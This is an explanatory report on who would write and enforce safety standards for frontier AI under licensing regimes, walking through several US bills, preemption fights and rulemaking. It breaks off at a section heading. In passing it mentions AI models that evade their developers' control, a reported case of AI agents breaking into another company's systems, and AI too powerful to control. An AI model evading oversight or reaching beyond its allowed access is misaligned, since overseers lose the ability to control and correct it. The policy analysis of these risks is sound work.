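# Who sets AI safety standards under a licensing regime, and how the standards would be enforced

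## How a licensing regime works and where its standards come in

Under a licensing regime for artificial intelligence, the law requires a company to get permission, called a licence, from a public authority before it trains, uses or releases certain AI models. The authority can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it. Proposals for such regimes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. American laws and bills mostly define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

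Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), these regimes all require a company to get permission before it starts, report to the government regularly, and follow rules that make the activity safer. The white paper had 24 contributors from universities, policy institutes, AI companies and elsewhere.

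Safety standards are the stated requirements an official uses to judge a developer or its model. An official without them can still refuse a licence, but nobody can predict the refusal or check it afterwards. A licensing regime therefore needs someone to write the standards and someone to act when a company breaks them, but licensing proposals often don't say who would do either job.

### Licences and the alternatives

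Under a licensing regime, a company must wait for the authority's approval before it goes ahead. Under the simplest form of registration, the company only has to tell the authority that it exists and what it is building, and can then carry on. A disclosure duty requires it to publish or report facts such as test results and accidents. Under voluntary certification, an outside body attests that the company meets a standard, but a company without the certificate may still sell its product. Liability applies after somebody has been harmed, when a court decides whether the company must pay.

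Licensing also differs from ordinary supervision, though people confuse the two. Under supervision, a legislature can make safety standards binding and let a regulator fine companies that break them, without requiring them to get permission first. Anderljung and colleagues treat supervision as a separate option because it punishes breaches after they happen, while a licence is meant to prevent them. A licensing authority would also want registration and disclosure, since it cannot judge models it does not know about.

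### Where the proposal came from

Licensing became a prominent idea in Washington on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) quotes him asking Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would also ensure compliance with safety standards and could revoke licences. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short bipartisan framework calling for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

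Both documents were outlines. A fuller text came in December 2024, when Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a new under secretary. The bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would make the release of an AI system conditional on taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

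### From legal mandate to sanction

The 2024 bill is useful because it specifies every step between a law and a penalty. The table lists those steps, the bodies that could carry out each one, and the body named in the bill.

| Step | What it involves | Who could hold it | The 2024 U.S. Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Naming the models and the dangers | Legislature | Congress covers models above 10^26 operations and five kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber |
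| Written standard | Turning the dangers into requirements | Legislature, regulator, standards body, developers | The under secretary designs the tests and scoring rubrics; the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develops or picks the security standards |
| Evidence | Testing the model and reporting the results | Developer, private auditor, government laboratory | The developer runs the government's test and sends in the findings |
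| Decision | Comparing the evidence with the standard | Regulator, minister, court | The under secretary may open a review, has 90 days to finish it, and may prohibit release |
| Supervision | Watching for breaches and new dangers | Regulator, licensed private verifier | The developer reports on how it is carrying out the standards |
| Sanction | Punishing or stopping a breach | Regulator, prosecutor, court | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

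Different bodies can be responsible for different steps, and the choice of who sets the standard (the second row) matters most. If a legislature passes the mandate but leaves the standard to an agency, the agency decides most of what the regime requires. If the legislature leaves the standard to the developers, the official who makes the licensing decision can do little more than check whether a company kept its own promises.

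By a strict definition, the 2024 bill did not create a licence. It barred companies from releasing a model that the under secretary had prohibited, but it did not expressly ban releasing one during a review. The under secretary was also free not to open a review. The Commerce Secretary could have closed the gap with a regulation on timing. Without one, the office would have had only a veto, which it would have needed to use before the company released the model.

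### What the licence covers

A government can license the developer, the training run or the release. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish licences to develop from licences to deploy, and add that at either stage the authority could license the activity or the company.

The most familiar arrangement is to license a model's release. The developer finishes the model, tests it, and shows the authority that it meets the standards before releasing it. This resembles the law on medicines, under which a manufacturer may sell a drug only after proper testing.

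But a finished model can do damage before its release. Someone can steal it, or an employee can leak it. Developers also use models internally and test them with small groups, and they may keep some for their own research and never put them on general sale. For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues suggest a development licence as a possible complement. Its holder might have to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. They cite two American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

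Licensing the developer means judging an organisation. A recent example is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal published as a framework in October 2026 but has not yet introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a scheme modelled on the oversight of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, and every charter would need to be approved again after ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, so the framework would license both the company and the product. It does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would have to apply.

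The activity that requires a license limits which standards the authority can apply. When a company applies to start a training run, there is no model to test yet, so the authority can judge only the company's plans, security and record. At release, it can examine what the model does.

### Process, measurement and principle

Some standards prescribe a process, with steps such as hiring outside testers or assessing risk before training. An inspector can check compliance fairly easily, but a developer can follow every step and still end up with a dangerous model.

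Other standards require a measurable result without prescribing the method. The Brookings essay gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, set criteria for the signal but had no say in how the manufacturer designed the toy. Regulators can do this for radio because engineers know how to measure a signal. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that AI still lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and they wanted investment in testing to come before strict enforcement.

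A standard can also be a broad principle, such as a requirement that a developer reduce a risk "sufficiently" or act "reasonably". Such wording still applies when the technology changes, but it leaves whoever interprets it to decide what the developer must do. The developer may learn what the words mean only when an official or a judge rules against it.

The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 combined all of these. It required standards for a process, red-teaming (organised attempts to make a model misbehave), and it also required a measurement. The under secretary would set a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without a frontier model, and the test would look for an increase over that baseline. If 2 amateurs in 100 can complete some step towards a weapon unaided and 10 in 100 can do it with the model's help, the increase is 8 percentage points. The bill did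 not settle whether 8 points is too many. That would be a judgement based on a principle. The under secretary would write a rubric for "sufficient safeguards" and could prohibit a model that posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security.

### The case against licensing

The Brookings essay is also the best-known short statement of the objections. Its author chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He argues that a licence is above all a way to keep out everyone who does not hold one. Broadcasters once accepted duties of fairness and diversity in return for their licences, but over the years they lobbied most of those duties away and kept the protection from competitors. He expects the large AI companies to do the same with an AI licence, and the call for licensing came from the head of one of them.

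Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents, that officials without expertise can fall under the industry's influence, and that rules written too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and would have the government subsidise compliance for smaller firms.

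The other objection in the Brookings paper is that licensing would not work, because anyone can download an open model and modify it. The paper compares this to pirate radio, which needs only cheap equipment; the FCC once traced a station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The objection is persuasive against licensing as a remedy for fraud or faked video, which do not require a frontier model. It is weaker against a licence aimed at mass-casualty weapons, since a threshold of 10^26 operations deliberately excludes laptop-sized models. It becomes stronger again if an open model below the threshold, or one from a country with no such law, acquires the same dangerous abilities. A licensing requirement can stop an open release beforehand but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

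Still, the author calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the standards and the expert federal agency, extend both to AI providers generally, and drop the licence. So someone who opposes licensing on these grounds still has to decide who writes the standards and who enforces them.

### A worked example: the American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Commerce Department would write regulations for the AI models the bill covers, in coordination with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified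 version. The developer would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The NSA has 30 days to review it, until 31 March, and can extend the review by another 30, to 30 April. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA could extend a review only once. If the NSA recommends on 20 April that the developer block a class of questions about viruses, the developer generally has to do so before it may release the model. If the reviewers are overstretched and have not finished by 30 April, the developer may release the model on 1 May, regardless of its capabilities.

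This is approval by default. If Congress changed that clause so that no answer from the agency meant refusal, the same developer would still be waiting on 1 May with the same model. The developer would then lose time when the agency was slow, whereas under the bill the public gets a model that nobody in government has finished examining.

In a hypothetical example, an agency with four review teams, each needing 60 days per model, could finish about 24 reviews a year. If developers submitted 36 models and major updates a year, about 12 would be released unreviewed under approval by default. Under refusal by default, the queue would grow by about 12 a year. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity to replace government review, but his deadline makes the NSA's capacity just as important.

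Each default can also be abused. Where silence means approval, a developer has a reason to submit too little information and wait for the deadline to pass, so the law has to specify when the review period starts. Under the 2024 Senate bill, the 90 days began only once the under secretary had accepted the developer's notice. Where silence means refusal, an agency can block a product by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason, so developers need some way to force an answer, such as a court order. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that favours the developer more than Gottheimer's does. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk.

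The reported procedure specifies who examines the model, for how long and for which dangers, but not what counts as safe enough. For example, it sets no limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. The Commerce Department could set such limits in its regulations, in advance and for every developer. Otherwise, the NSA would set them one model at a time, in recommendations that other developers might never see.

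### Whether any such law is in force

Congress does not appear to have enacted a licensing statute for frontier models. Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, dated 18 November 2026, still treated federal safety rules for these models as proposals. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that had received the most work, relies on safety plans, incident reports and outside review. In September it was waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and at the end of November one of its sponsors was still rewriting it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

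The White House has not claimed a general licensing power either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models, and MeriTalk notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. However, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) records that his administration used export controls that same month to force two of Anthropic's models off the public market.

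## What legislatures can decide and what they must delegate

Some questions in a safety law depend on values, and a legislature can answer them without technical testing. It can choose which companies the law covers, which harms count, how much risk the public should bear and which official makes the decision.

Testing methods are harder to put in a statute. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, an examiner needs a set of tasks, a way to score the answers, and a score at which to stop the release. All of these go out of date as models improve. A new federal law generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If the president vetoes it, supporters need 67 votes there and 290 in the House, as 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out. An agency can revise a regulation without any of those votes. Some tests may also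 need to stay confidential, since a developer could train a model to pass a published one. Legislatures therefore tend to write the aim into the law and leave the method to an official.

If a legislature sets a vague aim, it delegates more than the choice of method, because whoever chooses the passing score also decides how much risk is tolerable. A court may then ask whether Congress gave the agency enough guidance.

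Congress can also decide which official is responsible by creating an office and listing its duties. Otherwise the executive can reorganize the work as it likes. The Commerce Department's testing unit began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will also ask how its mission, staff and independence have changed.

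### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department every year, but it would license only the private verifiers who assess the largest developers. It still contains detailed answers to the questions that the drafters of a licensing law would face.

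The bill keeps the usual threshold for a frontier model, more than 10^26 operations, and counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. The copy of the bill on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website prints the number as "10✖26", or 260, but her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure.

The bill then sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development. Both totals cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

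| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework is adequate |

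A company has to pass both tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on training but earned only $40 million in three years would stay in the bottom tier. It would have to report the theft of a model, but it would not have to publish a framework or allow audits.

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. He argued that tying coverage to substantial investment spares start-ups needless red tape. The spending test would do that without the revenue test. A model can be dangerous without paying customers, and the bill's own assessments extend to models that a developer uses only internally.

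### Which harms count

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The model must also have played one of these parts in the incident:

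- it gave help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity by the federal government.

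These are political choices, and Congress is the right body to make them. They leave out lost jobs, discrimination, most fraud, and harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model helped to kill 400 people in ten unrelated attacks, 40 in each, with no other injuries and little damage, none of the attacks would qualify.

The numbers are easy to apply after a disaster, but a safety law has to work before one. At that stage the important words are "foreseeable" and "material". The bill does not define them, so an official, a verifier or a judge would have to decide how likely a disaster must be before a developer has to act.

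### How much risk is tolerable

The bill sets a test for the largest developers' precautions. A verifier would assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

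The natural way to write this down is as a comparison of expected values. If the model may bring benefits of size bᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and may cause catastrophes of size cⱼ with probabilities qⱼ, it passes when

Σ pᵢbᵢ > Σ qⱼcⱼ

Comparing the two sides requires a common unit, and the bill does not provide one. It does not specify the monetary value of a life, the period over which to count benefits, or whose benefits count.

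A hypothetical verifier expects a model to bring $40 billion of benefits and worries about a single catastrophe, an engineered outbreak that kills 100,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the outbreak would cost $1 trillion, so the model passes if the chance of the outbreak is below 4%. A verifier who puts the chance at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and passes the model, while another who puts it at 5% expects a loss of $50 billion and fails it. There is no history of such outbreaks to show which estimate is more accurate.

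The verifiers' disagreement is one problem. Another is that the first verifier applied the test correctly and still passed a model with a 1-in-100 chance of killing 100,000 people. If the model's expected benefits doubled, the test would allow twice the risk.

The definition also does not expressly require developers to take cheap precautions. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would, by the first verifier's estimate, halve the risk and reduce expected losses by $5 billion. The model passes without it, because the test compares total benefits with total risk and does not measure what one more safeguard would achieve.

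One argument for weighing a frontier model's benefits against its risks is that a rule that tolerated no risk would forbid every such model. Medicines regulators routinely accept side effects in return for a cure. But the patient who risks the side effects is usually the one who hopes for the cure, and a clinical trial can measure both. A frontier model's benefits go largely to its users and owners, while an outbreak started with its help could kill people who have never used it.

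Licensed verifiers could apply the test. To get a licence, an organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to find its plan adequate. The under secretary could use the rules on minimum requirements for assessments to make all verifiers weigh benefits against risks in the same way. Otherwise, each verifier will need its own way of weighing them, and the developer will choose which verifier to hire.

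In a document on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the use of private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Agility is a good reason to let verifiers design tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how many expected deaths are acceptable.

Congress could narrow the gap without writing any tests. It could cap the allowed probability of a catastrophe regardless of the benefits, or let a developer count benefits only after taking every reasonable precaution. Someone would still have to estimate the probability, but any dispute would then be about the facts.

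The bill also does not itself make it a violation to fall short of acceptable mitigation. The verifier would recommend corrections and refer any imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

### A threshold that can only rise

The drafters expected 10^26 to become outdated, so they told the under secretary to review the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending at least every two years. Each threshold should be at the level most likely to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The under secretary must consider, among other things, "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

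But the bill lets the under secretary only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms call for a lower threshold, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and the number needed halves every year. A developer could reach it with 10^26 operations in 2027 and 5 × 10^25 in 2028, and the bill would cover neither model, because a frontier model must exceed 10^26 operations.

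The bill lets an official raise the thresholds but not lower them, and there are sensible reasons for this. Inflation pushes companies over a fixed sum of money, and cheaper computing may bring harmless models above 10^26. A one-way power also prevents an agency from extending its own reach to small firms, which the sponsors promised to leave alone. But the official cannot correct a threshold that is too high, which is the more serious mistake because it lets a dangerous model escape regulation, whereas a threshold that is too low creates paperwork for harmless models.

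The definition counts the computing that a developer uses to train and modify a model, but it does not mention the computing used to train another model whose outputs the developer uses as training data. A small model trained on a large model's outputs could therefore fall below the threshold. The emergency-order section covers such derived models, but only after the Commerce Secretary has issued an order against the original.

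The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, instead requires a joint resolution of Congress to change the definition. Like an ordinary law, the resolution must pass both chambers and then go to the president. Congress could widen or narrow the bill's scope, but no official could change it alone. This process would delay updates, and unless the resolution had a special fast procedure, 41 senators could keep an obsolete threshold in place.

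Under either bill, only Congress could lower a threshold that has become too high. The bills differ on raising it, which the FRONTIER Act lets an official do. A better design might also let an official lower the threshold after giving Congress advance notice, or apply the rules to a particular model below it based on that model's test results.

### Federal floors and ceilings

Congress also has to decide whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling for state safety laws. A floor lets states add stricter rules, while a ceiling bars state and local governments from demanding more than the federal standard does. A weak standard therefore does far more damage as a ceiling, because states cannot strengthen it.

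The July text of the FRONTIER Act forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at state frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

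Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill is narrower and has no expiry date. Critics have sometimes confused the two. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, attacked a three-year provision, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His objection applies with more force to the July bill because its preemption would not expire.

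Two features of the clause deserve more attention than they have had. The bill defines an AI developer, for this purpose, as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. A state could therefore lose the power to make a developer below 10^26 operations report the theft of its model, although the federal bill would not require a report either. (The effect on audits and transparency is less clear, because those parts of the clause refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to frontier models.)

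The bill would also bar state laws immediately, while giving large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the bar would apply that day. The under secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks would be due by 28 August, and the first frameworks required under federal law would be due on 1 March 2028. For up to a year, neither the states nor the federal government could require a framework from developers that state law had previously covered.

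LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill narrowed the preemption somewhat.

### The November revisions

Trahan's new summary of the bill, published on 19 November 2026, replaced the ceiling with what she called "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. The revised text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models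 with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

A floor raises its own delegation problem. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective." Some cases are easy. The July bill requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, so a state deadline of 24 hours is stricter and one of 15 days is weaker.

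Under the July bill, incident reports go confidentially to the under secretary. If a state required developers to publish them, the reports would warn customers but might also show attackers where a model is weak. Unless the bill's final text names someone to weigh that benefit against the risk, a judge will have to do it, probably after a developer sues.

### The argument for one rulebook

The White House wants a national standard that limits the states. Its legislative framework of March 2026 describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI.

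The administration has moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's frontier-safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. If he is right, the administration needs a statute to get a binding national rule.

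Industry bases its case for preempting state AI laws on cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state requirements burden companies that operate nationally, especially small ones. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because CCIA assumes that preemption would speed up AI adoption.

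The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a few laws on catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast also notes that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The argument about small companies is weaker for these laws too, because few small companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The interstate argument is stronger. A developer that releases one model nationwide will often find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. California could then set policy for Texans, who had no vote on it. Fiefia himself accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and would leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states.

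Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has not acted, and that states have learned which rules can pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state bills through June 2026. The most demanding bills had failed, and those that became law mostly resembled existing industry practice. This suggests that a federal bill modelled on the state laws would require little new from the leading developers. The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is weakest before the federal standards are written, because Congress would be asking states to give up existing rules for ones that an official has yet to draft.

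Shared enforcement is a partial compromise. Even the July bill lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers under the federal standard. A state could then enforce that standard when the federal government did not, but it could not impose stricter requirements.

### The bills after the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no later action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pushed in August for a September committee vote. He also wanted new rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

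The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is also still a proposal. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on the same day as Trahan's revisions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a plan for legislation. Readers cannot test its definitions, as they can the FRONTIER Act's, until the sponsors publish a bill.

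The elections made a stricter bill more likely to pass but did not guarantee it. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. Even if they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. A federal floor makes a veto more likely because it would omit the limit on state laws that the White House has sought. Supporters could try to attach parts of a bill to legislation that Congress has to pass.

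Newer proposals would have Congress settle more in the statute itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November that includes mandatory safety thresholds, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Congress could write the waiting period into law as a number of days, but someone would still have to decide which models were powerful enough to trigger it. The safety thresholds would need test methods from the start.

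Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A ban settles how much risk is tolerable more firmly than any weighing of benefits. But Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", and an official would need a way to recognise such a system before anyone built it.

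## How a regulator would write the standards

When Congress leaves a safety standard to a federal agency, the agency normally writes it through rulemaking, the public procedure for making binding regulations. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lists the rules that the under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to write and sets deadlines for the main ones.

### From statute to final rule

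Rulemaking starts with an instruction in a statute. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks on nine topics. These include the thresholds at which a developer treats a model as dangerous, how it decides whether to release the model, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine what a trained model does).

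Officials draft a proposal and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Anyone may then comment. A developer might argue that a test costs too much, and a biologist might point out that it misses the hardest step in making a pathogen. Officials have to consider the comments, then publish the final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Opponents can sue, so officials need evidence that will persuade a judge. The agency generally has to repeat the procedure to change the rule.

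Giving public reasons for a standard is awkward when the standard depends on a secret test, but officials could publish a rule that names the dangerous capability, the passing score and how to dispute a result, and keep only the test questions confidential. Commenters could then challenge the passing score without seeing the questions.

### The 180-day deadline

The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules. They cover the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. If the act were enacted on 1 March 2027, as in the earlier example, all three would be due by 28 August.

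To allow 45 days for comments and 44 days to read them and revise the rules, the office would have to publish its proposals by 31 May. It would have only three months to open, hire staff and draft all three sets of rules.

The bill sets no penalty for a missed deadline. If the rules were late, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks by 1 March 2028, with only the statute's nine headings to follow. Under the security heading, they would have to describe how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, so a developer with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. Late rules on verifiers would also delay the assessments of the largest developers, which have up to a year to hire a verifier after the under secretary licenses the first one with capacity for the work.

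The bill also leaves some doubt about whether the minimum requirements are binding. Its fines apply to violations of the section that lists the nine topics, but that section's framework provisions do not mention the under secretary's requirements. A developer whose framework covered every topic but fell below the minimum could argue that it had not violated the section. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a phrase.

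The under secretary must review the framework rules at least once a year, but models change faster than that. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, reports that the computing power used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If that rate continued, the largest training run would roughly double in size during the 180 days and quadruple between annual reviews. A developer that released a major model every three months would release four between reviews.

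Officials need time to revise a rule after they review it. If they issued the first rules on 28 August 2027, waited a year to review them, and spent another 180 days on the revision, the new version would appear in late February 2029. A weakness found in September 2027 could therefore remain in the rules for about 17 months. The bill lets officials start sooner. They could also write rules that need less revision, which is the main argument for broad principles.

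### Broad principles and detailed rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses driving to explain the choice between rules and principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, which the police can enforce by measuring a driver's speed. If the law instead requires people to drive at a reasonable speed, it sets a principle, and an official has to judge afterwards whether each driver complied.

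Detailed rules work badly when the science is unsettled, as it is in testing for dangerous capabilities. Testers can often uncover more of a model's abilities by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. The best technique differs from model to model, and the developer's staff usually know best which one to use. If a regulation prescribed one technique, testers following it could miss an ability that a skilled tester would otherwise find. A principle such as "use adequate methods" lets testers improve their work without waiting for a new regulation.

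A broad principle also lets a developer claim that a weak test was adequate. Officials then have to judge each case, which takes more money and expertise than checking whether a developer followed a rule. But companies can game rules too. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests.

They recommend deciding how specific each requirement should be based on how well experts understand the risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, and who has the expertise to write the details. By this reasoning, rules on what developers must report to the government could already be quite specific, because officials know what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold that information. Requirements for testing models should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards.

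Under one proposal, the law would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and would set detailed rules only where good practice is already clear. Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how developers applied the principles. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, the government would urgently build its own expertise. As good practices emerged, officials would turn more principles into rules.

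American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements and shifting towards principles from the 1990s. By then it was clear that the requirements could not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and many people considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that a major difference from AI is that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators started with more expertise than the industry.

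The shortage of expertise in government is also the weak point of their sequence. They assume that officials are better at assessing a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in a safety case is often easier than writing the case. But an official who cannot tell a good test from a bad one will have to take the developer's word that its tests are good. Until the government hires people who can judge the tests, a principle may add little to self-regulation.

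A few procedural rules would help during that period, because even an inexperienced inspector can check whether a developer tested a model before using it internally, kept the records and reported the results on time. The paper allows for such rules and accepts that a more rule-based approach might be better if its assumptions are wrong.

### Protecting model weights, written both ways

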